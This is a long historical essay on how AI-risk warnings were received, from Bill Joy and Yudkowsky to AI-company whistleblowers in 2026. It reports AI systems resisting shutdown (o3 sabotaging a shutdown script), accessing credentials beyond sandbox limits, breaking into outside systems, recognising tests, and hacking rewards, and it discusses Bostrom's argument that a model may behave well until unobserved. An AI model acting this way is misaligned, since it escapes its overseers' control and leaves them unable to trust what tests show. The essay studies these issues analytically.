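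Joy's own argument covered robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying robot or germ can multiply out of control. Joy thought that making one would soon take only knowledge, without the rare materials and big factories that nuclear weapons need. He thought a breakthrough leading to nanotechnological "assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, and thought an intelligent robot might be possible by then. He wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous.

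John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they accused him of tunnel vision and of treating every step after the first as trivial, which they compared to counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Futurists of the 1950s had expected every house to have its own small nuclear power plant, they argued, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Consumer boycotts were already doing the same to genetically modified food. They also argued that nobody had laid out a route from computer simulations of nanotechnology to working devices, so useful ones were "probably decades away".

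Brown and Duguid called worries about robots premature. They argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that self-copying technology was a real problem but objected to making the threats seem so large that possible solutions looked insignificant.

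Brown and Duguid were right about nanotechnology, and their reasoning was sound. The twenty years have passed, and nobody has built an assembler. Their argument about robots depended on machines being unable to learn. It held until machines could learn, which took long enough that "premature" was a fair description in 2000. Joy did better on hardware. A leading AI chip of the 2020s does roughly a million times as many operations a second as a personal computer of 2000, although at lower precision.

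They and Vinge disagreed most about whether society can hold a technology back. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies and governments expect to lose something by falling behind in AI, while nobody expected to lose a war or a market by not having a reactor in the basement.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts and his later warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky had neither a degree nor a university post. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which originally aimed to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous unless its makers designed it to be friendly, and in 2001 he published a long proposal for how to do so.

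By 2008 the warning had reached an academic press, which published Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that year. He opened the 2006 draft by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". One of his examples was a proposal to train machines on pictures of smiling people so that they would want people to be happy. He wrote that a powerful machine trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, because these would fit what it had learned as well as real happiness did. Wiener had made the same point earlier, and Yudkowsky applied it to a machine that learns its goal from examples.

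Yudkowsky's record of predicting dates is bad. Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected Yudkowsky's old forecasts in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum because he thought people deferred too much to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

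Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's arguments in a late 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very fast. Yudkowsky thought one project might suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, more through clever design than through huge amounts of computing. Hanson expected slower progress, spread over many organisations. Today several companies with enormous data centres are within months of each other, which is much closer to Hanson's picture. Yudkowsky has answered that Hanson made a bigger mistake on another point. Hanson expected AI to need a great deal of separately gathered knowledge, but a few general learning methods have achieved a great deal.

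Readers who replied to Garfinkel objected that he had listed Yudkowsky's failures and left out his main success, which was seeing that the problem existed when hardly anyone else did. Yudkowsky was also about 20 when he made the worst of the forecasts, and he had long asked people to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person. That request is reasonable for his opinions, but it excuses less of his forecasting record, since the debate with Hanson came later. Both sides can be right, because identifying a problem and predicting when it will arrive are different skills. Garfinkel's list is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's numbers, but it doesn't weaken the smiling faces example.

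### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the most compact version of the argument in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asks the audience to consider a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It goes like this:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. A robot that somebody has switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
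3. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt.
4. A future version with a different goal would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its present goal.
5. A better program would play better chess, so it has a reason to improve itself, and it will treat any barrier as one more problem to solve.

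Nobody has to design the robot to want to survive. This point was missing from Wiener's comparison with slaves and Good's discussion of the off switch.

Omohundro supported it with a theorem from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to go round in circles and never be better off. According to the theorem, an agent avoids all such traps only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some measure of how good each outcome is. Omohundro concluded that self-improving machines would end up behaving this way.

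The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to. An agent that puts a high value on stopping when told to can be consistent, and nobody can trick it into going round in circles. The trouble comes from the argument's first step, which gives the robot a goal about the world and has it value nothing else. Real chess programs have beaten every human player for years without resisting anyone, because the only actions they consider are moves on the board. Omohundro's claim applies to machines that can take a wider range of actions and know that they have an off switch.

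He also considered a robot that records its wins on an internal counter. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it will change the counter directly instead of winning. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. The experiments on reward hacking show that this is the hard part for trained systems.

Omohundro had expected people to agree and start working on safe designs. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he recalls audience members standing up "red in the face" and screaming that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as people, or that his argument applied only to systems that had evolved, only to those built on logic, or only to emotional ones. He writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. Ten years after the talk,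 *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Dutch university project Responsible Intelligent Systems, still attacked the idea.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, gave the first official answer. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later responded to Bostrom's warnings. Most of the participants met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

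Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these fears suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The report hardly explains why the outcomes were unlikely, and the closest it comes is noting that researchers themselves found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

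The panel's members still wanted research on checking how complex systems might behave, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was. They judged nearer dangers well, foreseeing malicious software that would learn about its victims and asking how people would respond to machines that appeared to care about them. Horvitz followed the panel with a study meant to last a century, and his *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the study's origins to the panel.

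Although a summary reported "overall skepticism", the members did not all agree. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cites a newspaper article in which one of them, David McAllester, called it inevitable that machines would design smarter versions of themselves. By contrast, *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes another member, the philosopher and historian of AI Margaret Boden, as sceptical of long-range technological prediction in general.

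The co-chair Bart Selman later gave a franker account in the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman). He recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel felt they were too alarmist. Five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he said, because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He added that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before the networks succeeded.

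### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, organized the scattered arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He combined Omohundro's argument with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine will not become kind just by becoming clever. If some machine then gets far enough ahead of everyone else, its goals determine what happens to people.

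Bostrom also explained why testing might not help. A machine with unwelcome goals has good reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and to change its behaviour only when they can't. Its makers then couldn't treat good behaviour in a laboratory as evidence of safety, because a dangerous machine that was waiting would behave the same way as a safe one.

None of this depends on superintelligence arriving soon, and Bostrom wrote that his argument did not include a claim that a breakthrough was close. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) argued that the threat deserved attention, even though it predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists expected. It called for work to begin because, it argued, making such AI safe would take several decades.

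Bostrom and Yudkowsky misjudged how people would build the machines. In much of their writing, they assumed that programmers would have to specify a goal. Bostrom pointed out that a programmer who wanted a machine to value happiness would have to define it, in the end, in terms of mathematical operations and addresses in a computer's memory. Nobody writes such a definition for a language model, which learns what people mean by happiness from what they have written.

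Researchers still dispute how much this damages the argument. Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasts, argued in 2023 that language models understand human values well, and that people who had expected this to be very hard should admit it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people wanted, and that the difficulty was getting it to care. The distinction is real, and Good already assumed that machines would understand people when he warned that they might manipulate their operators. But if a machine knows what people mean, its makers can use that understanding as a target for training, a possibility that the older writers made little use of.

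### Overpopulation on Mars

Public figures including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates took up the warning after the book came out. In February 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng about it. Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu and had taught AI at Stanford and built systems at Google. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

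People usually quote this as mockery, but Ng granted that the problem could become real and disputed only the timing. He had grounds for thinking it was not close, because translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms.

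That was good evidence in 2015, but it soon went out of date. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and in 2017 its researchers published the design behind today's language models. This change took two years rather than hundreds, though whether it counts as significantly different is debatable.

The Mars comparison also holds only if nobody can do useful work on a distant problem. That is probably true of overcrowding on an uninhabited planet, but it was already doubtful for AI, since Ng's fellow panellists on the AAAI committee had asked in 2009 for research on checking the behaviour of complex systems. Ng repeated the comparison in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reports that he said he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

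### Bostrom in Phoenix

In early 2016 the AAAI invited Bostrom to speak at its annual conference. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University with a grant from a programme that Musk had paid for, described the reaction in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. On a panel afterwards, Etzioni got a laugh by saying the talk had contained no data, though he admitted that the problem made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiment could test for one. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had greeted the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing only how to abuse it.

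Dietterich's question was the most useful. Even a partial answer took ten years, and it came from measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Conitzer noted that Vardi's comparison gives reason for both reassurance and concern, because some fears will prove unfounded and some dangers will be ones nobody has thought of.

Conitzer attributes the hostility to the field's history. Its researchers had twice promised too much and lost funding and standing. They had regained respect by working on narrow problems and avoiding anything that looked like hype, as talk of superintelligence did. They had also seen problems such as chess solved by specialized methods that were of little use for other problems, and had come to conclude each time that the hard part lay elsewhere.

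### What Etzioni asked the fellows

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His main objection, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), was that the frightening picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program, for example, is clever but does nothing on its own. In 2016 he told GeekWire that the idea of AI taking over had no foundation, because AI systems had only ever done very narrow tasks.

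In March that year the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, including creativity, wisdom and social skills, followed by the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows, or 41 per cent, replied.

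| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5 per cent of the answers fell into that category. One fellow he quoted, in a passage that BioEdge reproduces, wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and the "Donald Trump" of AI.

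The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that Etzioni had only asked experts when they expected superintelligence, and had inferred from their answers that they saw no threat. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", so the article counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore climate change. The headline could as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

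They added that Bostrom's own survey had asked about danger, and that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But they overstated the evidence by writing that Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers. Only 29 of the hundred replied. Those 29 were among 170 respondents, the largest share of whom came from a conference on general AI, where one would expect people to take the subject seriously. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reported the survey, describes general AI as "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most researchers of the time.

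Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump but stood by the value of his data. Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because when people expect something to happen doesn't show whether they think it will be dangerous. By 2019 the magazine had changed its headline to the milder claim that most experts thought AI was less of a threat than readers might think.

Four years after the survey, Etzioni said what would change his mind, which McCarthy and the Serbelloni group had not done. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's summary, lists his warning signs that general AI was near: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of Turing's test. In one such test, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the program must say what "it" refers to. Language models have answered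 questions like that reliably for years, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Models now design machine learning experiments, though people still choose most of the problems. Doctors use AI but remain in charge. By Etzioni's criteria, it is more or less time to worry about general AI.

### Hinton, Bengio and Matthews change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, and his group at Toronto built the network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had come to believe that digital networks might learn better than brains. Thousands of copies of one network can each study something different and then share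 what they learn by exchanging their weights, which brains can't do. Turing had made a similar point in 1951 about machines talking to one another.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, signed a letter in March 2023 asking companies to pause training their largest models. Because of ChatGPT, he had come to think that human-level AI might be five to 20 years away, when he had previously expected it to take decades or centuries. He has also said that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could do great harm, and that he had avoided the question himself.

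*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that both men signed a statement that May calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither had been a fierce critic before. A blog post by Korbonits (2015) lists both of them, along with Etzioni, among the signers of an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. They mostly changed their estimate of when the danger would arrive, and with it how much the danger mattered to them.

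Experts still disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks it is effectively zero. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", but agreement among people who chose to work on a danger is weak evidence of how large it is.

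In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists and criticised their interest in AI in a *Vox* article. He feared that a movement that could help the world's poorest people was becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that didn't exist. In May 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He explained that he had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for it. He had also distrusted anything that took several leaps of imagination, a bias he now thinks much of the academic world shares.

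Matthews now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is no longer disinterested. He says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, but he does not say that everyone he met in 2015 was right about the danger. He points out that they disagreed with one another about it.

### Models that exceed their permissions and recognise tests

Omohundro's argument can now be tested on machines that act in the world and can learn that they may be switched off. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 runs out of 100, the model sabotaged the shutdown program, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, and found that models complied once told plainly that the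 shutdown took priority over the task. Both findings fit Omohundro's argument fairly well, since he claimed only that being off would stop a machine from finishing its task, not that the machine would fear it. The DeepMind result also shows that a clear instruction can outweigh this reason to resist shutdown, at least in today's models.

Models also take resources nobody has given them. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new Claude Mythos 5.2 inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in about 3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Outside such tests, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already broken into other companies' systems that year. These agents escaped confinement by finding weak points in the software, whereas Vinge's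 prisoner talked his way out.

The fall from 39 per cent to 3 may be excellent progress, but nobody can be sure how much of it would carry over to ordinary use, because the model often suspects that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that a pre-release version considered the possibility in nearly every alignment test the institute ran. This is a mild form of the difficulty Bostrom described. Recognising a test is only the first thing a model would need to carry out a plan of behaving well in order to misbehave later. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 has such a plan, and Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour as low.

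The catastrophe remains a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, and it still has critics. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists recent papers that question whether growth in AI can keep accelerating or whether a shortage of computing power would stop it.

| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Unresolved |
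| Vinge: confining very capable machines is impractical | Partly borne out |
| Joy: a breakthrough to molecular assemblers by about 2020 | Mistaken |
| Joy: an intelligent robot may be possible by 2030 | Unresolved |
| Brown and Duguid: useful nanotechnology of Joy's kind is decades away | Borne out |
| Yudkowsky: advanced nanotechnology by 2010, and his team's AI surpassing people around then | Mistaken |
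| Yudkowsky: clever design will matter more than huge amounts of computing | Mistaken |
| Omohundro: capable systems will resist shutdown and gather resources unless carefully designed | Partly borne out |
| Bostrom: good behaviour in tests may not show that a machine is safe | Partly borne out |
| Bostrom: superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe | Unresolved |
| The 2009 panel: an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control are unlikely | Unresolved |
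| Ng: the danger is too distant for useful work | Mistaken |

### Why the researchers were slow to agree

Selman's recollection is some of the best direct evidence for the filtering claim in any of these cases. He co-chaired an official panel and remembered that the warnings came from outside the field and seemed overblown, and the panel's report contains little argument that would otherwise explain its verdict. Conitzer adds that AI researchers had a motive, because people who talked about superintelligence endangered the researchers' reputation.

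But that motive would work against any dramatic claim, accurate or not. The panel rejected Kurzweil's utopia as well as the loss of control. In 2009, anyone who looked up the people giving the warnings would have found a small institute that had recently expected to build a superhuman AI by about 2010, and would have had to judge its reasoning separately from its dates. Omohundro's critics have less of an excuse, because he gave no date and described a mechanism simple enough to check in their heads. By his account, many of them got angry instead of checking it.

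If having a stake in AI kept people from judging the warnings well, someone without one should have done better. Matthews had no stake in AI in 2015 and did no better, though he isn't a clean test because he had taken the experts' silence as evidence. Russell is harder to reconcile with the filtering claim. He co-wrote the field's standard textbook and had as much invested in AI as anyone on the panel, yet he accepted the argument years before ChatGPT.

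## Warnings from employees of AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Stuart Russell could side with the people his field distrusted without much fear of losing his professorship at Berkeley, but employees of AI companies have less protection. Their employer judges the warning, has a financial interest in the answer, and can fire the person who gave it. Their cases therefore test the filtering claim more directly than the earlier ones, but they are also harder to interpret because companies rarely explain firings fully in public.

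### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In autumn 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues, asking whether language models were getting too big. Google already used one in its search engine.

In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google's staff off it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would settle on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group to complain that the company silenced minority staff. On 2 December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately because parts of that email fell short of what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

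Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, when they needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for their coverage of the literature.

Google fired Mitchell the following February, saying she had moved confidential files and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She may have broken a rule, and Google may also have looked harder for a violation because of what she was searching for.

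### How the paper's claims have held up

Dean's complaint about energy was justified. The paper relied on an estimate that one automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers, including Dean, calculated in 2021 that the estimate was 88 times too high for Google's own computers. But Google had run the search and hadn't published the figures, so outsiders had to guess. Models have since become far more efficient, but their total electricity use has still risen. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

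"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) correctly warned that language models would absorb prejudice from web text. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models which described Black Americans favourably when asked directly still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The paper also warned that developers were collecting more data than they could document. A Stanford index of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (April 2026). Some of that fall is probably due to commercial secrecy rather than to datasets too large to document.

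In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the parrot stands for a program that strings words together "without any reference to meaning". Philosophers still argue about whether that describes language models. The paper also claims that such models succeed only at tasks where manipulating the form of language is enough. This claim was wrong as a guide to what larger models would be able to do. Models have since chosen which experiments to run, and in November 2026 Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. The claim covers such tasks only if "manipulating the form of language" is defined very broadly.

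| Claim in *Stochastic Parrots* | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ever larger models will have a serious environmental cost | Partly borne out |
| Models trained on the web will absorb its prejudices | Borne out |
| Developers will use data that nobody has properly documented | Borne out |
| Fluent text will lead people to see a mind behind it | Borne out |
| People will use models to mass-produce extremist or misleading text | Partly borne out |
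| Models do not understand language | Unresolved |
| Models will succeed only where understanding isn't needed | Mistaken |

The claim about misleading text gets a middle grade. Propagandists do use the models, but OpenAI reported in 2024 that none of five such campaigns had gained much of an audience by using them.

It is hard to show that Google's managers thought the accurate claims in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" were false. Dean objected to what the paper left out. In January 2022, a year after Gebru left, Google's own paper on its chatbot LaMDA warned that people might confide in programs that imitate humans.

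### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, tested LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe it was sentient, and in April 2022 he sent executives a document with excerpts from his conversations with it. In one, LaMDA described being switched off as something like death. Google rejected his conclusion. He invited a lawyer to represent the program, spoke to congressional staff, and in June told his story to the *Washington Post*. Google put him on leave, then fired him in July.

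Google said it had reviewed Lemoine's claims extensively, found them "wholly unfounded" and spent months trying to explain this to him. It said it fired him for breaching its confidentiality rules. Lemoine said he was raising an ethical concern, and that his belief about LaMDA rested on his religious convictions because science had no agreed definition of sentience.

Few researchers defended Lemoine. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared him to the dog that hears its master's voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Lemoine had put together the published conversation from several sessions, and he had raised the subject himself by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people to know it was sentient. When the *Post*'s reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one.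 If a yes counts as a sign of sentience but a no is blamed on how the question was asked, the conversations can't be evidence either way.

Google dismissed this warning in the strict sense, by judging it false, and had good reason to, though nobody has a test that would settle what, if anything, LaMDA felt. Within twenty months the company had parted with two people who had co-written a largely accurate paper and one who had made a claim with almost no support. According to the strong form of the filtering claim, the mistaken warning should have fared better. Three people at one company are a tiny sample, but Google doesn't seem to have treated them differently based on who was right.

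### Leopold Aschenbrenner's two documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control machines more intelligent than themselves. The company fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. He said he sent it to some members of the board after a security incident and received a formal warning for doing so.

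He was fired over a different document, about the preparations that human-level AI would require. He had shared it with three outside researchers after removing everything he thought was sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says he was told that he was fired, rather than warned again, because of the security memo.

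OpenAI said Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disagreed with his description of its security. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messages early in 2023. OpenAI had told its board about the breach before Aschenbrenner joined. The breach gave his worry some basis, but it doesn't show that the company ignored him.

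His account, if accurate, contains an awkward detail for anyone who wants to use it as an example of a dismissed forecast. A company that thinks 2027 is a silly date has no reason to keep it secret. By April 2026, as Axios reports, OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. That isn't quite the same milestone, but it is close enough to suggest that the argument in 2024 was about who could say such things, and to whom. (How his published forecasts have fared is a separate question.)

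### The right to warn

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher who left in 2024. The company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, even though this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press found out.

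In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

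OpenAI had already released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. VentureBeat, which reprinted the letter, noted that a week earlier the company had announced a safety committee that included many of its own directors. In September OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. That gave staff a better place to raise concerns, but the update did not cover what would happen to anyone who raised them outside the company.

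Senator Schatz's office noted in a letter that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did so itself. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing press reports of the insiders' warnings. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to investigate. The law does not clearly cover talking to an outside evaluator. Congress had still passed no such law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues described a newer case. OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

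### The firings at OpenAI in October 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company let the evaluator METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang had managed safety programmes.

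A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety overseers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each also posted an account. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) report these accounts.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
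|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | That was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets, and he checked with his managers |
| Wang | Getting into an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, IT failed to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

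OpenAI publicly gave a "breach of trust" as its reason for the firings. It said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluator. It has published no details.

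The two sides agree on some of the facts. Wang says she did open the email, and Korbak and Balesni say they did talk a great deal to outsiders. They mainly dispute whether the rules forbade these actions. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, which is hard to reconcile with "clear policies". But the company may hold evidence about other breaches that it can't publish without exposing somebody's private messages, and an outsider can't tell whether it does.

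OpenAI's view of their warning is much easier to establish. The three wrote that people are losing the ability to monitor advanced models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Korbak and Balesni had been lead authors of an earlier paper that called this ability fragile. The three's letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that it was fragile and "trending in a negative direction". OpenAI fired the three, but one of its research leaders told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI gave the memo to NPR.

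The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. The fear did not come true, though it might have if the three had left without speaking out. In mid-November OpenAI announced that METR and three other groups would place assessors inside the company.

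### When the companies give the warning

By then the companies were issuing their own warnings, often in stronger terms than the ones that had got people into trouble. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) mentions two former Anthropic researchers who spoke out in early September. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a post by one former employee, Jacob Coxon, spread widely. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

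Afterwards, two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more worried. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a call for tools to slow automated AI development, compared with 13 signatories, some of them anonymous, for the 2024 letter.

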